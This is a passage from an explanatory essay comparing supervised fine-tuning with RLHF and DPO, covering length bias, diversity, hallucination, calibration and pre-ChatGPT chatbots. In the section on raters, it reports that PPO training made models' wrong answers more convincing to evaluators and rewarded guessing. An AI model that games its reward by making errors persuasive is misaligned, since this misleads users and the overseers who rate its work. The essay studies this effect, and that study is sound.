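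That result is damaging for small open models, though it probably overstates the problem for OpenAI's. Singhal and colleagues used reward models trained on public data, and automatic judges are known to favor length. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and monitored their judgments, and length explained only a third of the gap in their study. Their reward model was still biased toward length. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

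Some of the additional length is useful, since a one-line answer about the causes of stress, for example, may be too short. But longer demonstrations can also teach a model to write longer answers, so comparing a preference-trained model with an SFT model trained on terse examples, like InstructGPT's, exaggerates what preference training contributes.

Length doesn't explain all the effects of preference training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike their training data, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs differed more from that data. This matters for a general assistant because no set of demonstrations can cover everything people will ask. However, the RLHF models' answers to any one prompt were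 much more alike. That doesn't matter to someone who wants one polite email, but someone who keeps asking for a different story idea may get nearly the same one every time.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, also lists low variety as a known limitation of RLHF models. How much variety a model loses isn't fixed, though. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined story writing at successive stages of OLMo 2, an open model, and concluded that the effects of SFT and DPO depend on the training recipe and model size. It suggests that a model may keep more variety if developers repeatedly collect judgments on its latest answers instead of reusing a fixed set.

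### When a better teacher does the same job

In many experiments since 2023, a language model has replaced the human judge. This is cheaper, but it can give preference training an unfair advantage. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that developers often took their example answers from GPT-3.5 and their judgments from the stronger GPT-4, so the new model first learned from GPT-4 in the preference stage.

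Sharma and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone on answers written by GPT-4 matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by preference training on GPT-4's judgments. Most of the apparent gain from preference training had come from switching the teacher from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

They warned against extending this conclusion to human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A developer who can have GPT-4 rate answers can just as easily have it write them, but in 2022 OpenAI had no stronger chatbot to copy. Its contractors could recognize a good sonnet or a clear explanation of a tax rule more often than they could write one, and hiring people who could write all kinds of answers well would have cost much more.

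### Stage-by-stage scores since 2024

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its models after each stage of training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one such series, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (Olmo team, 2025) describes another. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct.

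| What the test measures | Model | SFT | + DPO | + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference (AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length) | Tülu 3 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | Tülu 3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| | Olmo 3 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Tülu 3 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Tülu 3 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
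| | Olmo 3 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

Preference training had by far its largest effect on chat. Even after correcting for length, DPO added about 220 points to Tülu 3 and 175 to Olmo 3 by the Elo formula. Knowledge scores barely changed. We would expect this pattern if preference training mainly changes how a model answers.

The gains in mathematics, 10.5 and 14.5 points, fit that explanation less well. Writing out more of the working would account for some of the improvement. Another likely cause is that language models supplied most of the preferences. In much of Olmo 3's data, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, so DPO was also a way of learning from a stronger teacher, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. The chat scores have a related weakness, because GPT-4o judged many of Tülu 3's training pairs and AlpacaEval 2 uses a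 closely related model, GPT-4 Turbo, as its judge.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, DPO added 8 points to Tülu 3's score and almost nothing to Olmo 3's, which started higher. Neither figure measures how much preference training improves instruction following in general.

The order of the stages also affects these numbers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, because a single sequence can't separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier ones. It studies the values that models express, but the problem applies equally to helpfulness. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) is closer to the question of usefulness. SFT alone often produced meaningful gains in preference tests, and DPO on a fixed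 dataset often failed to beat a large SFT model unless it started from one. At least for DPO, preference training adds more after SFT than its results on a raw base model would suggest.

Preference training can add little to SFT when a program can check every answer. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports on models trained to write logical arguments that a computer can verify. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the SFT version missed, but failed on 8 that the SFT version solved. With 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the share of answers verified as correct by 4.6 percentage points, making the model somewhat more dependable on problems it could mostly solve already.

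All these models are far smaller than GPT-3, and in 2024 *RLHF Deciphered* noted that nobody had yet comprehensively compared how RLHF and SFT models improve with scale. So the pattern across tests probably carries over to ChatGPT better than the size of any single gain.

### Why comparisons might teach more than examples

An SFT model learns from answers its demonstrators write, but they can often recognize better answers than they can write. In the Reddit experiment, for example, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human ones that its SFT stage had imitated. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the team's best model to the writers about 57% of the time. The team cautioned that this result might not carry over to real-world tasks. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers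 with broken web links, so careless judging may explain part of the apparent advantage of judging over writing.

The advantage of comparisons also depends on the task. Askell and colleagues tested how well models could tell better samples from worse ones after learning either from comparisons or by imitating good samples. Comparisons worked much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but there was little difference when a sample could only pass or fail, as with code and its unit tests. The quality of most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a rewritten email, is a matter of degree. However, the experiment tested only whether models could recognize better samples, not whether they could write them.

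Imitation also corrects every wrong token in the same way, regardless of how much the mistake matters. Suppose a demonstration states that people first walked on the Moon in 1969. Replacing "walked" with "stepped" would be harmless, but replacing "1969" with "1996" would be a factual error. SFT bases the penalty in both cases only on how little probability the model gave the demonstrator's word. A person ranking whole answers can ignore the harmless change and mark down the error. A version of this argument is that imitation can even teach a model to make things up.

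Rankings also show the model what to avoid. SFT raises the probability of good answers, and bad ones become less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1. The Olmo team found good evidence that rejected answers matter. More SFT on only the preferred answers from their comparison data made the model worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones improved it.

Finally, SFT doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each next token of a correct answer written by a person. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any errors. If it had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in a 100-token answer would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the demonstrations would not have trained it to recover. In PPO, the model writes the whole answer and the reward depends on the finished answer. Stiennon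 and colleagues expected this difference to matter most for long texts.

### Reinforcement learning or just the comparisons?

Most of these advantages belong to the comparisons and not to PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a developer can use comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward after the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Leaving out InstructGPT's pretraining term, the ideal solution is

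π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here r(x,y) is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, as before, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with a higher reward becomes more probable than it was under the SFT model, and a smaller β exaggerates the difference. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer is compared with another. DPO therefore puts the language model's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would be and makes this loss as small as possible:

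−E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x)))]

As in the reward model's loss, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. Training increases the first ratio relative to the second. It is about as simple to run as SFT and doesn't require the model to generate text.

In AlpacaFarm, DPO and PPO tied at 46.8% when a language model supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments. Dubois and colleagues didn't repeat the DPO test with people. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two more broadly and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data made a bigger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A developer with limited money would do better to improve the preference data than to change the algorithm.

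Best-of-n sampling is an even simpler way to use a reward model, because it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers, and the one the reward model scores highest will on average outscore a fraction n/(n + 1) of all the answers it might have written, which is 94% for 16 answers and 99.9% for 1,024. Yet AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers liked the best of 16 and the best of 1,024 about equally, at 51% each, probably because the larger search was finding answers that the reward model overrated. Writing 16 answers for each one shown would also have made a free chatbot very expensive to run.

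Rejection sampling avoids that extra computation by training the model on the selected answers. It hardly helped in AlpacaFarm, where it is called expert iteration, but Meta relied on it to improve Llama 2 over four rounds. Meta had far more comparisons and a much larger model, and it collected new judgments for each round. Bai and colleagues observed that reward during RLHF rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, much as it does when one picks the best of several answers.

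Still, PPO's small lead needs an explanation, because a reward model is trained only on the comparisons, so scoring new answers with it adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that under idealized conditions, training directly on the comparisons and going through a reward model lead to the same result. In the paper's summarization experiments, however, using a reward model worked better, even when both methods used the same comparisons and the same DPO loss and differed only in whether the model learned from new answers scored by a reward model.

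Their explanation is that a rule for judging answers is often simpler than a rule for writing them, and so easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that do well by that simple rule. To test this, they had the models write two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge, and the advantage disappeared. If they are right, reinforcement learning would have helped ChatGPT most with requests for stories, plans and long explanations, and least with questions with one-word answers.

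## Does reinforcement learning make a model invent fewer facts than imitation does?

One argument for RLHF is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to make things up, while reinforcement learning can teach it to admit that it doesn't know. Experiments support the claim about SFT, at least when it trains the model on facts it hasn't already learned. The claim about reinforcement learning depends on a reward that penalizes false statements, which human raters often miss. InstructGPT usually answered general-knowledge questions more truthfully than the SFT model, but it invented details more than twice as often when working from a supplied text.

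### How imitation could teach guessing

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, set out the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post from December 2021. Behavior cloning is another name for SFT on demonstrations. People write demonstrations from what they know, which may be more than the model knows. The model learns to answer as confidently as they do and has to fill the gaps with guesses, and nothing in its output shows that it is guessing. Gao gives the example of a model that can use a calculator for a small penalty. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely needs the calculator, so the model learns to use it rarely too, even if its own arithmetic is poor.

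John Schulman made a similar argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning how to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the training data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars. If the model already connects the film with science fiction, it learns to answer from facts in its graph. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off, and the answer "Solo" never appeared in pretraining, the model learns to produce a title that isn't in its graph.

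In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated the argument and limited it to questions the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may just memorize that answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalize and learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the right one. Conversely, a model that copies another model's "I don't know" may learn to withhold facts it does know.

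Commenters under Goldberg's post objected that if training adjusts all of a model's parameters, the model will learn that the film is called "Solo" and get the question right next time. Pretraining teaches facts in much the same way. The objection is fair for this film, but users will ask about many facts that no demonstration covers. The important question is whether learning unfamiliar answers makes the model worse at answering those other questions.

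### When admitting ignorance pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is more than 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%. With c = 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

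Ordinary demonstrations can't teach this threshold, because a person's "I don't know" reflects the limits of that person's knowledge rather than the model's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it can learn from the reward which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Schulman therefore proposed using SFT to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg explained that the SFT has to come first because a model that never says "I don't know" during reinforcement learning can never earn a reward for saying it.

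For reinforcement learning to reduce invented facts, the model needs some internal indication of whether its answer is right. Schulman thought language models had one, at least for simple questions. The argument doesn't require PPO specifically, because Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score for the model's answers as reinforcement learning.

### Raters who miss errors

A penalty for wrong answers works only if someone notices that they are wrong. Suppose raters catch a share d of the wrong answers and give the rest 1 point, as if they were correct. The model should then answer whenever p is greater than

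1 − 1/(d(1 + c)).

With c = 4 and raters who catch every error, the threshold is still 80%. If they catch half the errors, it falls to 60%. If they catch only one in five, it falls to zero, and the model gets the most reward by always guessing, as it would with no penalty.

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training with PPO and 65% afterward. If a model gains 1 point for an accepted answer, loses 4 for a rejected one and gets 0 for declining to answer, and evaluators accept every correct answer, that change would lower the confidence at which guessing scores better than declining from about 66% to about 43%. Training that makes errors more persuasive therefore reduces the expected penalty for guessing in the next round.

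Schulman ran into an error of this kind when he demonstrated ChatGPT for MIT Technology Review (2022). The chatbot wrongly described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as a GAN, then corrected itself after Schulman replied that he had read it was a diffusion model. Schulman could challenge the error because he knew the answer, but a rater who didn't know might have given the first description a high score.

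Another problem is that rankings don't directly set c. A rater who puts a correct answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer third has shown only that c is above zero. It could be 0.1, which would put the threshold at 9%, or 10, which would put it at 91%. According to The Decoder, Schulman saw this as a weakness of OpenAI's reward model, which predicted which of two answers was better but didn't effectively indicate how much better.

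When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it made the same argument as Gao, that supervised training misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. But it also said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and that making the model more cautious caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

### InstructGPT's invented details

In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT hallucinated in 21% of closed-domain tasks and GPT-3 in 41%. In a closed-domain task, such as summarizing an article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Those two figures make RLHF look very effective, but they leave out the SFT model. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI gave rates for all three kinds of model:

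| Model | Closed-domain answers with invented information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

OpenAI didn't explain why InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% here and 21% in the paper. By either figure, the SFT model hallucinated less than half as often as InstructGPT. SFT lowered the rate by about 34 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by at least 9. On this measure, commentators who say that RLHF made hallucination worse than SFT alone are right.

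One commenter under Goldberg's post defended RLHF on the grounds that these figures combine three model sizes. The commenter read the separate results as showing that SFT hallucinated less only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly. But a small lead at one size can't easily produce a 9-point gap in the total, unless OpenAI tested the two methods on very different mixes of sizes. The largest model is also the most relevant to ChatGPT.

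Length may better explain why InstructGPT invented facts more often than the SFT model. If both models were equally likely to invent something in each sentence, InstructGPT's answers would have to be about 2.3 times as long to account for the whole difference. PPO lengthened answers by about that factor in AlpacaFarm, though with a different base model. OpenAI didn't publish hallucination rates per sentence, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from length. The sample was probably also small, since only about 9% of customers' prompts asked for summaries, extraction or answers from a supplied text.

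These results don't refute the argument against behavior cloning, however. In a closed-domain task, the model and the demonstrator are given the same text, so the demonstrator has less opportunity to use knowledge the model lacks. Goldberg expected imitation to work well on such tasks.

### Answering from memory

TruthfulQA is a closer test of the argument. Many of its 817 short questions are about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table is calculated from scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for the 175-billion-parameter models, whose answers were judged by other models trained for that purpose. "PPO" is the version without pretraining text mixed in.

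| Prompt | Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| | SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| | PPO | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% |
| | InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to comment unless certain | GPT-3 | 56.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| | SFT | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
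| | PPO | 5.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| | InstructGPT | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |

With the first prompt, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the SFT model and more than twice as many answers that were both true and informative. This is the best evidence from the InstructGPT experiment that RLHF made a model more truthful.

The second prompt reverses part of that result. InstructGPT now gave false answers more than twice as often as the SFT model, which declined to give an informative answer to most of the questions. Under the scoring rule above, InstructGPT still scores higher if c is below about 0.45, and the SFT model scores higher if c is above that. A user might prefer InstructGPT when looking for ideas and the SFT model when checking a drug dose.

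Plain PPO beat both on this prompt, whatever the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain InstructGPT's poor result. The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to protect academic test scores may have brought back some common falsehoods.

TruthfulQA has two limitations as a test of the argument. First, its creators chose many questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which exaggerates GPT-3's weakness, though Ouyang and colleagues found that the PPO models also did significantly better on the remaining questions. Second, a model may have learned both the misconception and the correct answer in pretraining, so a true answer may show only that it chose the correct one, not that it can recognize when it knows neither. The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on model size. At 1.3 billion parameters and with the first prompt, InstructGPT's answers were true 29.7% of the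 time, compared with 32.4% for the SFT model.

### GPT-4's confidence after post-training

Gao argued that a good reward encourages calibration, because a model that is consistently too confident or too cautious gets less reward. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 report measured calibration on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

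The formula for RLHF's ideal solution shows how this can happen. Suppose an SFT model correctly assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and raises the first answer's probability to 80%, though that answer is no more likely to be right than before. Even a reward for correctness pushes the model to choose its best guess every time, so its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

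A model with distorted probabilities can still describe its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that when RLHF models were asked to state their confidence, their answers were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the error. GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training therefore doesn't show that RLHF made it worse at telling users when it was unsure. But post-training did make its probabilities less useful to developers who wanted to flag doubtful answers automatically. RLHF may not have caused all of the loss, because GPT-4's post-training also included other methods.

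### What happens when the training facts are unfamiliar

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument against imitation directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varied the share whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of this damage.

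That result largely answers the commenters' objection to the "Solo" example. The model can learn the title, but learning many such facts makes it less reliable on others. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT's SFT baseline on the demonstrations for much longer than it trained PPO's starting model. If the demonstrations contained many facts GPT-3 didn't know, the extra training may have made the baseline less reliable, and some of the difference on TruthfulQA may not come from RLHF.

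*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why fine-tuned models invent facts. A fine-tuned model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to respond to other unfamiliar questions, so training on confident answers leads it to guess, while training on "I don't know" leads it to give that response.

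Kang and colleagues found that reward models make the same kind of mistake. A reward model's scores for claims about an unfamiliar person are also guesses, and reinforcement learning favors the claims that the reward model overrates. The researchers trained more conservative reward models that were less likely to overrate such claims. Language models trained against these made fewer false statements in biographies and plot summaries than those trained against ordinary reward models.

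Preference training can also target accuracy instead of general approval. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ranked a model's answers by automatic estimates of how many of their claims were true, then trained the model on those rankings with DPO. At 7 billion parameters, the resulting model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. Meta had already trained Llama-2-chat with RLHF, so the experiment shows how much ordinary preference training had left uncorrected. It doesn't show what OpenAI's 2022 rankings achieved, because those came from people judging answers as a whole.

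### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarizes a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, which argues that models hallucinate because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. An ordinary accuracy score has no penalty for wrong answers, which earn zero, the same as "I don't know."

OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

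| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models how confident they must be before answering a test question, and setting the penalty to match. For a confidence threshold of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the rule above solved for c.

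Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker can also make models more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that ordinary training of this kind could reduce models' refusal rates by more than 80%. When unanswerable math problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

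*TruthRL* (2025) instead uses a reward that distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model invent more or fewer facts, depending on what it rewards. But these experiments used questions with known answers, which OpenAI didn't have for most of the requests it used to train InstructGPT.

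### Matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge

SFT can also teach a model when to decline to answer, provided its examples reflect what that model knows. In *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), developers ask the model the training questions, mark the ones it gets right as sure and the others as unsure, and fine-tune it on the result. The trained model was better at expressing doubt about unfamiliar questions, including on tasks it hadn't trained on.

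This weakens Goldberg's claim that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, though partly because his definition is broad. The method uses an external check on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, but turns the results into examples to imitate. Developers also need the correct answers in advance and have to repeat the check for each new base model because its knowledge will differ.

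OpenAI could have tried something similar in 2022 by having contractors check GPT-3's answers before writing demonstrations. Its FeedME method was a step in this direction because models had written many of its training examples. Those models had probably learned much the same facts as the one being trained, so their answers would include fewer facts that were new to it than human demonstrations would. But FeedME still relied on human ratings, so a false answer that impressed a rater could become a training example for the next model.

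## Why did earlier chatbots not catch on?

Several organizations had built chatbots from large language models before ChatGPT, and at least two had trained theirs with RLHF. Most did not release them to the public. The rest offered entertainment, small talk or scientific writing, or expected customers to pay and to write careful prompts. OpenAI was the first to give the public a free, general-purpose assistant. The earlier chatbots' failure to catch on is therefore some evidence about what a chatbot needed to become popular, but much weaker evidence about whether it needed RLHF.

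### The systems before November 2022

Some details in the table come from *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023). Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published this comparison two months after ChatGPT's launch.

| System | Base model | Post-training | RLHF | Access and price | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google, 2020) | 2.6 billion parameters, social media conversations | none | no | not public | human-like conversation | research paper |
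| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | 137 billion parameters, conversations and web text | SFT, with filtering and ranking based on human ratings | no | small groups of US testers, free | conversation on any topic | limited demo |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | OPT-175B | SFT on dialogue datasets | no | US adults, free | conversation and research | offensive and false replies within days |
| Sparrow (DeepMind, September 2022) | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | SFT, then RLHF | yes | not public | answers with evidence from the web | research paper |
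| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 52 billion parameters | context distillation, then RLHF | yes | not public | helpful and harmless assistant | held back until 2023 |
| Character.AI (September 2022) | undisclosed | undisclosed | unknown | anyone, free | talking to invented characters | popular |
| GPT-3 in the Playground (OpenAI, 2020) | GPT-3, later GPT-3.5 | none, SFT or FeedME | only from 28 November 2022 | registered customers, paid by the token after a trial credit | tool for developers | modest business |
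| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | 120 billion parameters, scientific text | none | no | anyone, free | scientific writing | demo withdrawn after two days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | GPT-3.5 | SFT on dialogues, then RLHF | yes | free with an account | general assistant | a million users in five days |

No two chatbots in the table differ only in RLHF, so the table can't show how much RLHF contributed. ChatGPT and BlenderBot 3, for example, were both free on public websites, but they had different base models, example conversations and purposes. RLHF alone didn't make a chatbot popular, because few people outside the field had heard of Sparrow or Anthropic's assistant. A free chat window wasn't enough either, because BlenderBot 3 had one and didn't catch on.

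### Google's chatbots for conversation

Google trained Meena to predict the next token in 40 billion words of social media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) judged it on whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. In the paper's example, when one person says "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but an enthusiastic reply about Roger Federer is. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures and people averaged 86%, but a chatbot can score well on both without helping anyone do anything.

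LaMDA had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena and a pretraining dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens, roughly nine times what GPT-3 trained on. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked crowdworkers to rate its replies and taught the model to predict the ratings. In use, LaMDA writes several candidate replies, discards those it predicts are unsafe, and shows the one with the highest value of

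3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would apply that label. To take an example with invented probabilities, suppose a user wants help with a cover letter. A question about the job might score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2, for a weighted total of 3.55. An anecdote about a strange cover letter might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a weighted total of 4.2, so LaMDA would tell the anecdote. Thoppilan and colleagues measured helpfulness separately when they gave LaMDA specific roles, and fine-tuning improved it significantly, but the ranking formula did not include it.

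A model with a "no" in the RLHF column may still have learned from human judgments, as LaMDA did. Thoppilan and colleagues used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 conversational turns from 2.5 million, then fine-tuned LaMDA on them. This resembles OpenAI's FeedME, except that a model did most of the rating. LaMDA's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and the researchers thought a base model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match that. OpenAI made a similar comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3, but LaMDA's gain came without reinforcement learning.

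From August 2022, Google let small groups of people in the United States try LaMDA in three narrow demos, one of which kept the conversation on dogs. Factual errors were probably one reason for this caution. Only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world had support in a known source, which would be a serious weakness in a product from the world's largest search company.

John Schulman later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meena and LaMDA seemed to be for fun conversations in which the model took on a persona, not for practical work such as improving his code. He was judging a competitor's models from examples in their papers, but his description fits what Google chose to measure.

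### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Within days, reporters got it to say that Donald Trump was still president, repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and criticize Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta defended the experiment and kept the site running because it wanted conversations with the public for its research.

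The chatbot's design may explain some of these replies. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that could search the web, copy a relevant passage from the results and base its reply on that passage. This was supposed to reduce hallucination, but it also allowed the chatbot to repeat false claims from websites. Its safety filter looked mainly for toxic language, with special checks for topics such as self-harm and Covid, so a politely worded false statement about an election could pass. When the filter flagged a message, the chatbot changed the subject, which would frustrate anyone who had asked a serious question.

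The ordinary quality of replies may have mattered more than the offensive ones, which drew the most publicity. In Meta's tests, crowdworkers rated 64.8% of the largest model's replies as good, compared with 43.0% for its base model with worked examples in the prompt. If each reply had an independent 64.8% chance of being good, only about 11% of five-reply conversations would contain no bad replies. Bad replies probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true share may be higher, but a typical user would still have seen a bad reply quickly.

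BlenderBot 3 also learned mostly from friendly conversations, answers to factual questions, and tasks such as booking services. Few of its examples would have taught it to write an advertisement or fix a program. Unsuitable SFT data could therefore explain its failure just as well as the lack of RLHF. The academic datasets used to train FLAN and T0 had a similar weakness.

Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022 and took the public demo offline on 17 November. Galactica was a base model for science, and users could ask it for an encyclopedia article or a literature review. It produced confident articles on absurd subjects, including the history of bears in space, and cited papers that didn't exist, sometimes attributing them to real researchers. Scientists objected that readers could easily mistake such text for genuine research.

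Galactica's benchmark results were strong for its time. *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters. The demo failed despite these scores, because a model can solve more math problems than other models and still invent references. Meta had also presented Galactica as a tool for organizing scientific knowledge, and fabricated papers are especially damaging in that use.

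ChatGPT appeared 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica, and it also made things up. Post-training had probably made it more truthful than a raw base model, but the launches differed in other ways too. People could use ChatGPT for jokes, emails and code, where an invented citation rarely mattered. OpenAI also had a smaller reputation to lose than Meta. So although Galactica's withdrawal is good evidence that hallucination could end a public demo, it is weak evidence that RLHF kept ChatGPT online.

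### Assistants that stayed private

DeepMind trained Sparrow with RLHF but didn't open it to the public. Sparrow was designed to support its answers with evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how it searches Google and reads extracts from the results before it replies. The interface can then show the user those extracts.

The assistant that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained with RLHF is the closest match to ChatGPT in purpose and training. Anthropic later said that it trained the first version of Claude, which grew out of this work, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. The public had no chance to try it then, so its failure to catch on doesn't show a lack of interest.

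A free release of either system in the summer of 2022 would have been a useful test. If Anthropic's assistant had spread as quickly as ChatGPT later did, that would have shown that a smaller base model with RLHF was enough. If it had failed, that would have shown that ChatGPT's success also depended on something besides RLHF and a chat window, such as OpenAI's stronger base model.

### Character.AI

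Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google and founded Character.AI. In September 2022 the company opened a free test version of its website, where people could talk to celebrities, fictional heroes and characters that other users had made. By March 2023, the press was reporting that the site got more than 100 million visits a month. That figure isn't comparable with a count of users, because one person can make dozens of visits, but it is large for such a new company.

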